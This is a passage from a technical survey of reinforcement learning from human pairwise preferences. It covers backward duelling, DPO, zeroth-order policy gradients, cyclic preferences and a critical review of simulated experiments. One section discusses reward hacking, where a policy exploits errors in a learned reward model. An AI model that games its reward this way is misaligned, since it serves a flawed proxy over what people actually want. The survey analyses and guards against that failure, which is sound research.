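Their algorithm searches for a reward and a value function that together fit the answers, roughly satisfy the Bellman equation and predict a large improvement over a fixed reference policy. Chen and colleagues show that fitting the reward first and then exploring with it can fail however many episodes the learner runs. For example, many rewards may fit the answers equally well, and the fitted one may give an untried branch a reward of zero. If the learner plans with this reward, it never visits that branch and never gets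 the answer that would correct the mistake. P2R, REGIME and posterior sampling avoid this problem because they don't rely on a single fitted reward while they explore.

Judging only whole trajectories can also make learning much harder. Chen and colleagues construct problems with two steps and known transitions, where the reward is a nonlinear function of a weighted sum of d features. About d²/ε² episodes are enough for a learner that sees the reward at each step, but one that sees only the total needs a number that grows exponentially with d. A comparison of two totals gives even less information. The backward algorithms may avoid this exponential growth if people can judge the last step by itself, because those judgments isolate the last reward.

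Pavlovic and colleagues replace the list of features with a kernel, a function that measures how similar two state-action pairs are. The learner can then use the answer to one comparison to learn about similar situations, even when states are continuous. They assume that the rewards and transition probabilities are smooth in the sense of the kernel, and that the link is logistic. Under these assumptions, their polynomial-time algorithm guarantees that average regret goes to zero for the whole Matérn family of kernels.

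The guaranteed progress can be very slow. Its rate depends on b = 1 + 2ν/d, where ν is the smoothness and d is now the number of dimensions of a state and action together. For b = 3, average regret falls like K^(−1/6) over K episodes, so halving it takes 64 times as many episodes. For b = 1.5, it takes about a billion times as many. With the usual √K regret, four times as many are enough. It is not known whether a better rate is possible. The known method for achieving optimal rates divides the space into regions, but a learner that gets one answer per trajectory can't determine in advance which regions the trajectory will cross.

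### Learning from a fixed set of answers

Sometimes the learner can't collect more comparisons beyond those people have already made. *When Does Trajectory-Level Supervision Permit Efficient Offline Reinforcement Learning?* handles this case with pessimism. Among the rewards and value functions that fit the data, the method selects the ones that make the current policy look worst relative to the policy that produced the data. It then shifts the current policy towards actions with higher estimated values and repeats.

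With n comparisons, the shortfall is of order H²√(C/n), times a factor that depends on the link. C is the largest ratio between how often the optimal policy takes an action in some state and how often the data contain that action in that state. With H = 5 steps, C = 10 and an allowed shortfall of 0.5 out of 5, the formula gives 25,000 comparisons, ignoring constants. If the optimal policy relies on an action that the data never contain, C is infinite and there is no guarantee.

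The paper also shows that with only one score per trajectory, reaching a shortfall of ε can require on the order of H⁴/ε² trajectories. The known lower bound is H³/ε² when the data include the reward at each step. The extra factor of H arises even in a chain with one state per step, so exploration and unknown transitions don't explain it.

These results assume that a trajectory's reward is the sum of the rewards at each step. If a trajectory instead counts as a success only when all H steps succeed, learning from a fixed data set may require on the order of 2^H trajectories, or about a million for 20 steps. The problem resembles the combination lock, but a backward learner can find the lock's last digit first because it chooses which endings to compare, and a learner limited to a fixed data set can't do this.

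### Can an estimated reward be trusted?

Agnihotri, Jain and their co-authors raise two objections to learned reward models. The true reward may not fit the model, and a policy may exploit errors in the estimate, which they call reward hacking. They add that existing comparisons are often biased and may not cover the situations a new policy creates.

Planning makes estimation errors worse because it picks the policy with the highest predicted reward. Suppose 100 policies are equally good and the estimate of each has an independent error with standard deviation 0.1. The policy with the highest estimate will be overestimated by about 0.25 on average. More data about familiar behaviour won't correct this if the errors are in the estimates for unfamiliar behaviour.

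Pessimism limits such mistakes. If one policy has an estimated value of 0.8 with an uncertainty of 0.05, and another has 0.9 with an uncertainty of 0.3, comparing the lower ends gives 0.75 against 0.6 and favours the first, although the second may be better. P2R can resolve the uncertainty instead, because it asks people about a trajectory whenever the plausible rewards give it different values. The usual practice of fitting one reward to a fixed data set and then optimizing it hard has neither safeguard. PSPL maintains a posterior over rewards, so the criticism in its paper applies more to relying on a single estimate than to estimating rewards at all.

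The backward algorithms have no reward model for a policy to exploit, but they can't generalize from conversations people have judged to other conversations.

If the class of rewards leaves out the true one, neither pessimism nor more comparisons can correct the resulting error. The guarantee in Chen and colleagues includes this error multiplied by C · H², ignoring constants and logarithms. With 10 states, 2 actions and 5 steps, C can be as high as 20, so the factor can reach 500. At that factor, if the best available reward and value functions are off by 0.001 at each step, the guarantee allows a loss of 0.5 when the largest possible total reward is 1.

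## Methods that adjust the policy directly, and preferences with no reward behind them

A learner can use comparisons to adjust its policy directly, without a reward model or a separate contest in every state. The policy is a formula with adjustable parameters, such as the weights of a neural network, and the learner uses the comparisons to decide how to change them. The same parameters determine the action in every state, so an answer about one situation also affects behaviour in others.

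### Zeroth-Order Policy Gradient

Zhang and Ying (2024), in *Zeroth-Order Policy Gradient for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback without Reward Inference*, use comparisons to find the direction in which a policy improves. Let θ be a list of d parameters and V(θ) the value of the resulting policy. Each update of their algorithm, ZPG, works like this:

1. Draw a random direction v of length 1 and create a second policy with parameters θ + μv, where μ is a small distance.
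2. Run both policies N times, which gives N pairs of trajectories.
3. Show each pair to m raters, and invert the link function to turn their votes into an estimated reward difference.
4. Average the N differences. The result, g, estimates V(θ + μv) − V(θ).
5. Add α · (d/μ) · g · v to θ, where α is the learning rate.

θ moves towards the second policy if that policy is better, and away from it otherwise. Dividing by μ turns the difference into a slope. A random direction picks up only a small part of the gradient (the direction of steepest improvement), and the factor d compensates for this.

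ZPG needs several raters per pair because the inverse link is curved. A single rater's vote share is 0 or 1, which the inverse logistic link would turn into an infinite reward difference, so ZPG caps the estimate at the largest possible difference. Every answer then counts as a maximal win or loss, and the average reflects only the win rate. In the jackpot example with every reward ten times as large, action 1 is worth 8.1 more than action 2 but wins only 34% of single comparisons under the logistic link. With one rater and a cap of 100, the average estimate is about −32, which pushes the learner towards the worse action. With a thousand raters, it is about +9. ZPG can therefore handle luck without batches, but it has to know the link.

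The distance μ can't be too small. With 100 parameters and μ = 0.01, an error of 0.001 in the estimated value difference adds 10 to the estimated gradient. But if μ is too large, the difference no longer measures the slope at θ.

The convergence guarantee assumes that V is smooth, meaning that its slope can't change abruptly, and that m is at least of order H², where H is both the episode length and the largest trajectory reward. If the learner picks one of its T successive policies at random, the expected squared length of the gradient there is of order

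H·d/T + d²·√(log m)/√m + H·d^(3/2)/√N

The terms shrink with more updates, more raters and more trajectories. Getting their sum below ε takes on the order of d⁸H³/ε⁵ answers, up to a logarithm. For 100 parameters, 20 steps and ε = 0.1, that is 8 × 10²⁴ answers. The bound also treats the steepness of the inverse link as a constant, although this steepness reaches 485 million for the logistic link with H = 20. The bound doesn't depend on the number of states, but it is too large to help decide how many answers to collect.

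A policy can also be far from optimal when its gradient is small. In the two-step example, going left leads to a choice between 5 and 0, and going right leads to a choice between 3 and 2. Suppose the policy goes left 1% of the time, picks the 5 only 1% of the time there, and always picks the 3 on the right. If each of the two uncertain choices has its own logistic parameter, the squared gradient is about 0.0009. The policy would count as converged at ε = 0.001, with a value of 2.97 instead of 5. Further updates would at first make going left even rarer, because its average return is currently close to 0. A backward learner finds the 5 before it compares left with right. Zhang and Ying expect global convergence if V satisfies stronger conditions such as convexity, but they call these conditions questionable in practice.

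### Voting when the link is unknown

*Sign-SZPO* (Zhang and Ying, 2025) removes the need to know the link. The algorithm uses comparisons of N pairs of batches, where each pair has M trajectories from the current policy and M from the perturbed one. If the perturbed policy wins most of these comparisons, the algorithm moves θ towards it by a fixed multiple of v. Otherwise, it moves θ the same distance in the opposite direction. The link only has to be smooth, symmetric and strictly increasing, with a positive slope at zero.

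The direction of the difference is enough because, for small μ,

V(θ + μv) − V(θ) ≈ μ · (∇V · v)

where ∇V is the gradient. If the vote is right, the step has a positive slope in V whichever direction v the learner drew. With v drawn from a normal distribution, the average improvement is about 0.8 times the learning rate times the length of the gradient.

The vote can be wrong however many comparisons it includes, because the better policy may lose most of them through bad luck. Let ε_M be the smallest value difference above which batches of size M reliably favour the better policy. Zhang and Ying prove that ε_M is at most of order H/√M, up to logarithms, which is the batch-size formula for BSAD solved for the value gap. (They define ε_M as the largest such difference, but any difference too large for two policies to have would satisfy that definition.) The expected length of the gradient,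 this time not squared, is then of order

√d · [ √(H/T) + 1/(√u′(0) · N^(1/4)) + √ε_M ]

where u′(0) is the slope of the link at zero. More updates and comparisons reduce the first two terms, but only larger batches reduce the third, and halving it can take batches 16 times as large.

### Direct Preference Optimization

Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), which Rafailov and colleagues introduced in 2023 for language models, needs neither perturbed policies nor a separate reward model. It starts from a modified goal, which is to maximize the reward minus β times the policy's divergence from a fixed reference policy π_ref, usually the model before this training. As Zhang and Ying explain, the best policy for this goal has a closed form. For a prompt s and a reply a,

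π(a | s) = π_ref(a | s) · exp(r(s, a)/β) / Z(s)

where Z(s) makes the probabilities add up to 1. Solving for the reward gives

r(s, a) = β · log(π(a | s)/π_ref(a | s)) + β · log Z(s)

Two replies to the same prompt share the last term, so it cancels when a person compares them. DPO puts the remaining log-ratio in place of the reward in the usual likelihood and maximizes

Σ log u( β·log[π(winner)/π_ref(winner)] − β·log[π(loser)/π_ref(loser)] )

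over the policy's parameters, with u as the logistic link. This is reward fitting with the policy itself as the reward model. The implicit reward of a reply is β times the logarithm of how much more likely the policy has made it.

DPO needs the reference policy because, without the penalty, the best policy would always give the best reply, and a probability of 1 doesn't show how much better that reply is. With the penalty, the probabilities depend on the difference in reward. For example, if two replies have rewards 1 and 0, β = 1, and the reference policy gives them equal probability, the best policy gives the better reply 73% of the time. But if the reference policy gives the better reply only 10% of the time, the best policy under the penalty still gives it only 23% of the time. Reducing β to 0.1 raises this to 99.96%.

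Minimizing DPO's loss (the negative of the sum above) on fixed data may not find even this policy. Suppose there are three possible replies, and the data compare only the first two, with the first winning 73% of the time. With β = 1 and a uniform reference, the loss is lowest whenever the first reply is 2.7 times as likely as the second. Probabilities of 0.73, 0.27 and 0 therefore give the same loss as 0.073, 0.027 and 0.9, and the third reply could be the best or the worst. If the first reply wins every comparison, the loss keeps falling as the second one's probability approaches zero, for any β. Zhang and Ying note that an earlier analysis of such losses by Azar and colleagues proved that optima exist, but not that the resulting policy is good.

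When a policy takes several actions, DPO adds up their log-ratios. Each log-ratio equals the action's value minus the state's value, both measured under the modified goal. If transitions are deterministic, as when a language model adds a token to a text, the state values cancel from one step to the next, and the sum is the total reward minus a constant. If transitions are random, the sum leaves out the luck in the transitions and measures the quality of the decisions, much like the regret model of Knox and colleagues. DPO's loss is then wrong if people judge the outcome instead. In the enlarged jackpot example, DPO fits the 34% win rate by making action 1 the less likely choice, although action 1 is better.

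Exploration can fill gaps in the data. XPO (Xie et al., 2024) adds optimism to DPO, so the learner tries behaviour that might be good. Zhang and Ying report that XPO converges to a global optimum for the penalized goal in multi-step problems, but only when transitions are deterministic and coverability is limited, meaning that policies can differ only so much in what they visit.

The table compares these methods with backward duelling.

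| Method | What it guarantees | What it needs | Large state spaces |
|---|---|---|---|
| BSAD | The exact optimal policy | Large enough batches, a unique best action in every state | No |
| PEPS | An ε-optimal policy | Higher value must mean more wins | No |
| ZPG | Approximately zero gradient | A known link, many raters | Yes, but the bound grows with d⁸ |
| Sign-SZPO | Gradient near zero, within a limit set by the batch size | An increasing link, large batches | Yes |
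| DPO on fixed data | No guarantee for the policy | Logistic link, reference policy, deterministic transitions | Yes |
| XPO | A near-optimal policy for the penalized goal | The same as DPO, plus limited coverability | Yes |

### Preferences that no reward explains

All these methods assume that a hidden reward lies behind the answers. Colaço Carr, Panangaden and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning with Pairwise Preferences in Long-Term Decision Problems*, describe two ordinary ways in which this can fail. One is a person who prefers whichever option is better on two features out of three. Suppose three flights rank as follows:

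| Flight | Position | Speed | Stability |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | best | worst | middle |
| b | middle | best | worst |
| c | worst | middle | best |

Flight a beats b on position and stability, b beats c on position and speed, and c beats a on speed and stability. A reward f would have to satisfy f(a) > f(b) > f(c) > f(a), which is impossible. Majority votes in a group can also form a cycle, even when each member has a consistent ranking. Larger batches removed the cycle that Xu and colleagues built from random payoffs, but they don't remove either of these two kinds of cycle.

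With no reward there is no highest value, so Wang and colleagues look for a von Neumann winner. This is a policy π⋆, possibly randomized, that wins at least half the time on average against every other policy:

Pr(a trajectory of π⋆ beats a trajectory of π) ≥ 1/2 for every π

A von Neumann winner always exists, whereas a Condorcet winner may not. If all three flights beat each other by equal margins, it chooses each with probability 1/3. With unequal margins the answer is less obvious. Suppose a beats b 90% of the time, b beats c 60% of the time and c beats a 70% of the time. The margins over one half are 0.4, 0.1 and 0.2. Let p, q and r be the probabilities of choosing a, b and c. The gains and losses against each flight have to balance:

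- Against a: 0.2r = 0.4q
- Against b: 0.4p = 0.1r
- Against c: 0.1q = 0.2p

The solution is p = 1/7, q = 2/7 and r = 4/7. Flight a has the biggest win, but the winner gives it the lowest probability because an opponent could answer it with c.

Wang and colleagues note that the von Neumann winner is the optimal policy if a reward explains the preferences and transitions are deterministic. It may not be optimal when transitions are random. In the payoff-based cycle of Xu and colleagues, the von Neumann winner chooses a₂, the action with the highest expected reward, only 71% of the time.

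### Finding the winner by playing a game

To find a von Neumann winner, Wang and colleagues make two independent copies of the environment and give one to each of two players. Each player sees only its own copy. At the end of an episode, a person compares the two trajectories, and the player whose trajectory the person prefers gets a point. At an equilibrium of this game, where neither player can gain by changing its policy, both policies are von Neumann winners.

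The game is easiest to solve when people judge only the final state, as when they inspect a kitchen that a robot has cleaned. Each player can then run a standard reinforcement learning algorithm with the point as its reward. Because the opponent is learning too, the reward for reaching a given final state keeps changing, so the algorithm must have low regret even when rewards change arbitrarily between episodes. In the tabular case, this takes on the order of S²AH³/ε² episodes and as many comparisons. With 10 states, 2 actions, 5 steps and ε = 0.1, this expression equals 2.5 million.

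Learning from people's judgments of whole trajectories requires more assumptions. *Human-in-the-loop* (Chen, Zhong and colleagues, 2022) assumes that the learner knows a class of possible preference functions and a class of possible transition probabilities. It also assumes that some policy wins at least half the time against every other. According to Wang and colleagues, such a policy, called a von Neumann winner, always exists because it may be randomized.

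Chen and colleagues' algorithm, PbOP, applies the idea behind RUCB to whole policies. It estimates the preferences and transitions by least squares, and keeps every policy that could still win at least half the time against all others, given the uncertainty in these estimates. From these policies it runs the two whose comparison is most uncertain and asks a person which trajectory is better. Regret, measured by the margin by which the winning policy beats the policies the learner runs, grows like √K over K episodes, with factors for the complexity of the preference and transition classes instead of the number of states. For linear models, they prove a lower bound that matches this up to a factor of √H and logarithms. But PbOP has to search through policies whose actions may depend on the whole history, and they acknowledge that it is computationally inefficient.

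### Borda scores and changing preferences

An option's Borda score is its chance of beating a randomly chosen option from the same set, counting a comparison with itself as one half. The score is defined even when preferences are cyclic. In the example with unequal margins, a scores 0.57, c scores 0.53 and b scores 0.40, so a is the Borda winner even though c beats it 70% of the time. The winner also depends on which options are in the set. Adding an exact copy of c lowers a's score to 0.50 and c's to 0.525, so c becomes the winner. The von Neumann winner changes only by dividing c's probability of 4/7 between the two copies.

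Tsuchiya and colleagues use Borda scores for the recommendation page that shows two items at a time. The user's preferences may change arbitrarily from one episode to the next, as long as the changes don't depend on what the learner does. They measure the learner's total loss against that of the best single policy in hindsight.

One comparison gives an unbiased estimate of every item's loss. The learner draws the left and right items independently and uniformly from all K items. The left item's estimated loss is K if it loses and zero if it wins, and every other item's estimate is zero. Each item is on the left with probability 1/K, so its average estimate equals its chance of losing. These random comparisons show the user poor items and may lead to worse states, so the learner makes them in only a small fraction of visits.

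With known transitions, regret over T episodes is of order (H³SK)^(1/3) · T^(2/3), and Tsuchiya and colleagues prove that no algorithm can improve on this by more than a logarithmic factor. With 5 steps, 50 states in total and 10 items, reducing average regret per episode to 0.5 out of a possible 5 takes about 500,000 episodes, ignoring constants and logarithms. Halving that regret takes eight times as many. In the environment used to prove the lower bound, every comparison that helps identify the best item also sends the user to bad states for the rest of the episode. If the items shown didn't affect the next state, the bound would be smaller by a factor of H^(1/3), or about 1.7 for five steps.

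### Why working backwards no longer works

A cycle in the preferences among actions in one state stops BSAD, because no action there can pass its test. Randomizing over the actions in the cycle would let BSAD continue, but it could still choose wrongly, because without a reward the action that wins a local comparison may be the wrong choice overall.

Suppose the environment moves at random to state L or state R, each with probability 1/2. In L the learner chooses between outcomes x and y. In R the outcome is always z. People always prefer x to y, y to z, and z to x. A backward learner compares x with y in L, and x wins every time. Now compare the two complete policies, each with its own random draw of L or R:

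| x-policy reaches | y-policy reaches | Comparison | x-policy wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| L | L | x against y | 1 |
| L | R | x against z | 0 |
| R | L | z against y | 0 |
| R | R | z against z | 1/2 |

The policy that chooses x wins only 37.5% of the time, so choosing y is better, even though x is the clear Condorcet winner in L. This couldn't happen if preferences came from a hidden reward and people never erred, because an outcome that beats y would do at least as well as y against every other outcome. Comparisons from the same state would then be enough to choose an action. With cyclic preferences, the learner also has to consider what its opponent might get in other states.

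Chen and colleagues point out that preferences over whole trajectories can also make the best action depend on the history, which a backward learner ignores. Changing preferences are a problem even without cycles. If an action wins 80% of its early comparisons and 20% of the later ones, BSAD may choose it before the change and never revisit that choice. If the change comes while B-RUCB is still comparing actions, its comparison record mixes old and new preferences.

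Working backwards does succeed against a fixed opponent. If the opponent gets y half the time and z half the time, x wins 50% of its comparisons and y wins 75%, counting ties as half a win. These percentages can serve as rewards, and the ordinary Bellman update then finds the best response. But the opponent must adapt too, so the learner has to repeat the calculation.

Colaço Carr and colleagues use this idea for tasks that never end, where people compare individual state-action pairs. Their algorithm scores each pair by how strongly people prefer it to a random pair drawn from the current policy's visits. It computes long-run action values from these scores and shifts the policy towards actions with higher values. The successive policies may cycle, so the algorithm returns a policy that visits each pair as often as they do on average. The margin by which any other policy can beat this one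 shrinks like 1/√K, where K is the number of rounds.

A linear program can find the exact solution if the transitions and preferences are known and every fixed policy eventually settles into a single set of recurring states. For 1,000 states and 10 actions, the program has 11,001 variables, whereas a direct search would have to consider 10¹⁰⁰⁰ deterministic policies.

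## What the simulated experiments show

The guarantees for BSAD and PEPS require thousands of comparisons or more, even in small problems. Simulations can show how the algorithms perform with fewer. In almost all of the tests below, a program with access to the hidden reward compares the trajectories in place of a person.

### BSAD on the jackpot problem

Zhang and colleagues tested BSAD on the jackpot example with D = 10. They changed it so that each episode begins in one of two start states, which have different probabilities. Both offer the same choice between the gamble and the certain payoff. The simulated rater always picks the batch with the higher average reward. Each algorithm's score is the true value of its current policy, averaged over 100 runs.

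With batch sizes (M) of 2 and 4, BSAD settled on the certain payoff, which is the worse choice. This agrees with the calculated win rates, which show that the gamble wins more often only when M is at least 7. With larger batches, BSAD found the optimal policy. The number of episodes it needed fell and then rose as M increased, which the theory predicts.

Zhang and colleagues then compared BSAD with a modified PEPS that also uses batches and explores with UCBZero, but for a fixed number of episodes. BSAD had the better policy throughout against each of the several exploration lengths they tried. This is the cleanest of their comparisons, because both learners get the same kind of answers and explore in a similar way. But the second step of this problem has only one action, so BSAD can leave that step immediately. If the modified PEPS explored that step for its full number of episodes, part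 of BSAD's lead came from skipping a step with nothing to learn.

The last comparison was with P2R and REGIME, which estimate a reward, and with ordinary Q-learning, which sees the rewards. BSAD did almost as well as Q-learning and better than the other two. It was also the fastest, in running times averaged over 50 runs on one processor:

| Algorithm | What it learns from | Running time |
|---|---|---|
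| BSAD | Batch comparisons | 171 ms |
| PEPS, modified | Batch comparisons | 179 ms |
| Q-learning | Rewards | 1,090 ms |
| REGIME | Comparisons, by fitting a reward | 4,614 ms |
| P2R with Q-learning | Comparisons, by fitting a reward | 5,898 ms |

Zhang and colleagues attribute the results of P2R and REGIME to the difficulty of fitting a reward model, and take them as some evidence that such models are unnecessary. But Q-learning fits no reward model and still took six times as long as BSAD, so reward fitting can't be the whole explanation. BSAD may have saved time by stopping once it had its answer. A few seconds of computing hardly matter when people make the comparisons, since the drone study took nearly five hours.

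The comparison was also probably unfair to P2R and REGIME. Both need noisy answers to learn how much more the jackpot is worth than the certain payoff, so an error-free rater would have put them at a disadvantage. If their rater was noisy, BSAD had a more reliable one. BSAD also gets more information from each question because its rater does the averaging, which isn't measured by counting episodes.

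The problem is also tiny, with two choices between two actions, which gives four deterministic policies. The start state is random, so the learner doesn't have to learn how to reach particular states. The second step has only one action, so the learner can't make a mistake there that would distort comparisons at the first step. The experiment therefore tests the duels and the stopping rule, but not the exploration bonuses or the backward order.

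### PEPS on grids and random problems

Xu and colleagues used two larger kinds of problem. In the first, the learner crosses a 4 × 4 grid from the upper left corner to the lower right, moving right or down. Three randomly chosen cells each give a reward of 1/3. The second is a set of problems with 20 states, four at each of five steps, whose transitions and rewards are drawn at random.

The experiments compared PEPS with Dueling Posterior Sampling and with EPMC, a 2013 method by Wirth and Fürnkranz that uses preferences to simulate action values. Each algorithm had between 2 and 8 episodes per non-terminal state. On the grid that is 30 to 120 episodes, which gives PEPS 15 to 60 comparisons. The simulated raters followed the logistic link, with the reward difference divided by a constant c. They almost never erred at c = 0.001, but at c = 1 they chose the better of two paths whose rewards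 differed by 1/3 only 58% of the time.

With the near-perfect rater, PEPS almost always found the exact optimal policy on the grid. Its bound for a preset accuracy of ε = 0.1 is more than 100,000 comparisons, even before constants. PEPS could succeed with fewer comparisons because moves on the grid have no random effects and one reliable answer can settle a choice. With c = 1, the results of all three methods on the grid varied widely. On the random problems, PEPS outperformed both other methods by more than two standard deviations over 32 repetitions, while EPMC barely improved with more episodes.

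PEPS had no clear advantage on the grid when the rater followed a very noisy linear link. Under this link, the better path's chance of winning exceeds 50% by only 0.01 times the reward difference, so a path worth 1/3 more wins 50.3% of the time. By Hoeffding's bound, estimating such a small margin takes over 100,000 answers. No method could have learned much from 60, so this result doesn't show which method is better.

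PEPS still performed best on the random problems with this rater. This is harder to explain, because even a reward difference of 3 gives a win rate of only 53%, and PEPS had at most 80 answers for 20 states.

Tuning may have contributed to the method's lead. Xu and colleagues tried 108 combinations of settings, from three learning rates, three bonus sizes for exploration, three bonus sizes for the duels and four rates of random exploration. They ran both rivals with default settings. Choosing the best of many noisy results can produce a lead by chance, so fresh runs are needed to confirm it. They did, however, use the version of Dueling Posterior Sampling that had performed best in its own paper.

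Xu and colleagues acknowledge that both rival algorithms were built to keep regret low, whereas this test scored only the final policy. The PEPS they tested explored with Q-learning to save computation, but the version with the guarantee uses EULER.

### Tests of methods that estimate a reward

Agnihotri and Jain tested a practical version of PSPL on two standard problems: RiverSwim, where the learner must swim against a current to reach the large reward, and MountainCar, where a weak car must build momentum to climb a hill. PSPL's final policy was better when the simulated rater knew the reward better, answered more decisively or had supplied more comparisons in advance. With 1,000 comparisons supplied in advance, PSPL did better than Dueling Posterior Sampling and LPbRL, a logistic method based on Dueling RL.

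The comparison with LPbRL is uneven because LPbRL, unlike Dueling Posterior Sampling, received none of the earlier preference data. PSPL kept its lead when its assumptions about the rater's competence were wrong, and when the rater always chose the trajectory it believed was better instead of answering with logistic noise. These results come from five runs per setting.

A further test used Pick-a-Pic, a collection of over 500,000 human choices between generated images. PSPL started from 50,000 of these choices and then ran 100,000 new episodes for each group of similar prompts. An automatic scorer, which combined a model of human image preferences with an aesthetic rating, supplied the preferences for the new episodes. The same scorer graded the final images, and PSPL's scored higher than those of Dueling Posterior Sampling. Training took 3.73 hours for PSPL and 3.52 hours for Dueling Posterior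 Sampling. The test shows that PSPL can learn to produce images that score well with this scorer, but not whether people would prefer them.

Schlaginhaufen and colleagues had their learner balance a pole on a moving cart in a physics simulator. In each of 30 rounds, it fitted a reward, improved its policy with a standard algorithm called PPO, and received comparisons of five pairs of trajectories, based on the simulator's built-in reward. Over ten runs, the learner performed about as well as PPO trained on the true reward, using at most 150 comparisons where PPO used 4,915,200 reward values. The version that selects informative comparisons used the fewest.

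Those two numbers measure different things. The learner ran 30 PPO updates in each round, or 900 in total, while the baseline ran 50. If every update gathers the same amount of experience, the learner used 18 times as many simulated steps. Schlaginhaufen and colleagues acknowledge that they tested only simple control tasks with synthetic answers.

### Giving credit to single steps

A comparison of long trajectories doesn't show which step made the difference. *PAWS* (Taranovic, Celik and colleagues, 2026) measured how much this matters in simulated robotics. The method learns a score for each action such that the total over a segment predicts which segment the rater prefers. Many sets of scores produce the same totals, so a single action's score can be badly wrong even when the total is right. PAWS therefore uses only the totals. It trains the policy to imitate the recorded segments, giving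 more weight to segments with high totals and equal weight to every action within a segment.

Taranovic and colleagues compared weighting whole segments with weighting each action by its own score on ten robot-arm tasks, such as opening a door, with ten runs per task. With 500 answers, the policy succeeded in 78% of attempts with segment weighting and 63% to 67% with action weighting. With 50 answers, it succeeded in 51% to 52% and 40% to 44%, respectively. They also learned the scores from 64-step segments and then used shorter pieces to update the policy. Success fell from 78.2% with the full 64 steps to 69.9% with 16 and 64.3% with 8.

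The data somewhat favoured whole segments. They came from four policies of different skill, so good actions tended to appear together, and Taranovic and colleagues expect less benefit when a segment mixes good and bad actions. The rank correlation between PAWS's ordering of segments and the expert's was 0.22, better than the 0.05 for single-step weights but still low.

Backward algorithms largely avoid this difficulty, because the two sides of a comparison differ systematically only in their first action. But these algorithms need states to recur, whereas PAWS can learn from a fixed set of recordings in which no state appears twice.

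This study was also the only one of these to collect new answers from people. Ten people each made 50 comparisons on two tasks, and each run used one person's answers. On the door-opening task, the two versions of PAWS succeeded in 82% and 86% of attempts, compared with 77% for the best rival. On the button-pressing task, they succeeded in 56% and 57%, compared with 55%, a difference well within the margin of error.

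### What the tests can settle

The table sets out who answered and how large the problems were.

| Study | Method | Who answered | Problems | Runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | BSAD | Error-free program | Two choices between two actions | 100 |
| Xu and colleagues | PEPS | Programs, from error-free to very noisy | 16 cells; 20 states | 32 |
| Agnihotri and Jain | PSPL | Programs; people for the earlier image choices | Two control problems; images | 5 |
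| Schlaginhaufen and colleagues | Random exploration | Program | Pole balancing | 10 |
| Taranovic and colleagues | PAWS | Expert policy; ten people on two tasks | 14 robot tasks | 10 |

There is strong evidence that batch size matters when the rater averages perfectly. The failures at M = 2 and M = 4 follow from arithmetic, and the simulation confirms that BSAD behaves accordingly. The simulation doesn't show that people can average well enough to benefit from larger batches, because no people judged the batches. The evidence for adaptive stopping is also good, but it comes from a single small problem. The benefit should carry over to larger problems, because a fixed exploration length suits some states better than others, but its size there is unknown.

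The tests don't show that large systems can do without reward models. BSAD did best on a problem with four policies, where it didn't need to generalize from one state to another. Such generalization is the main reason to have a reward model. In the robotics tests with 500 answers, Preference Transformer, which fits a reward model, succeeded in 73.5% of attempts on average, compared with 67.6% for CPL and 59.8% for IPL, which don't fit one. With 50 answers, CPL and IPL did worse than imitating the recordings. The methods also differ in other ways, so the robotics results aren't decisive.

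A better test would use a task in several sizes, such as conversations of one to ten turns, and have people judge the comparisons. Backward duelling can run only at the smallest size, so the larger sizes need a method like Sign-SZPO, which adjusts the policy by majority vote. DPO would be a poor choice because it fits a reward implicitly. All learners should start from the same policy and get the same amount of tuning.

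The learners should also get the same amount of people's time, instead of the same number of questions. If people read 10,000 conversations for each learner, they can make 5,000 comparisons of single conversations, but only 208 comparisons with 24 on each side. One learner should fit a reward model to single comparisons and another should fit one to batch comparisons. BSAD differs from P2R and REGIME both in using batches and in having no reward model, and the learner that fits a reward model to batch comparisons would separate the two effects.

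After training, people who took no part in it should compare the resulting policies. About 740 comparisons are enough to estimate a win rate to within 5 percentage points with 95% confidence. The experimenters should also check how well each fitted reward predicts people's choices between conversations from the final policy. If a learner with a reward model loses and its predictions have become poor, the reward model is the likely cause. If the predictions are still good, the cause is probably how the learner optimized the policy.
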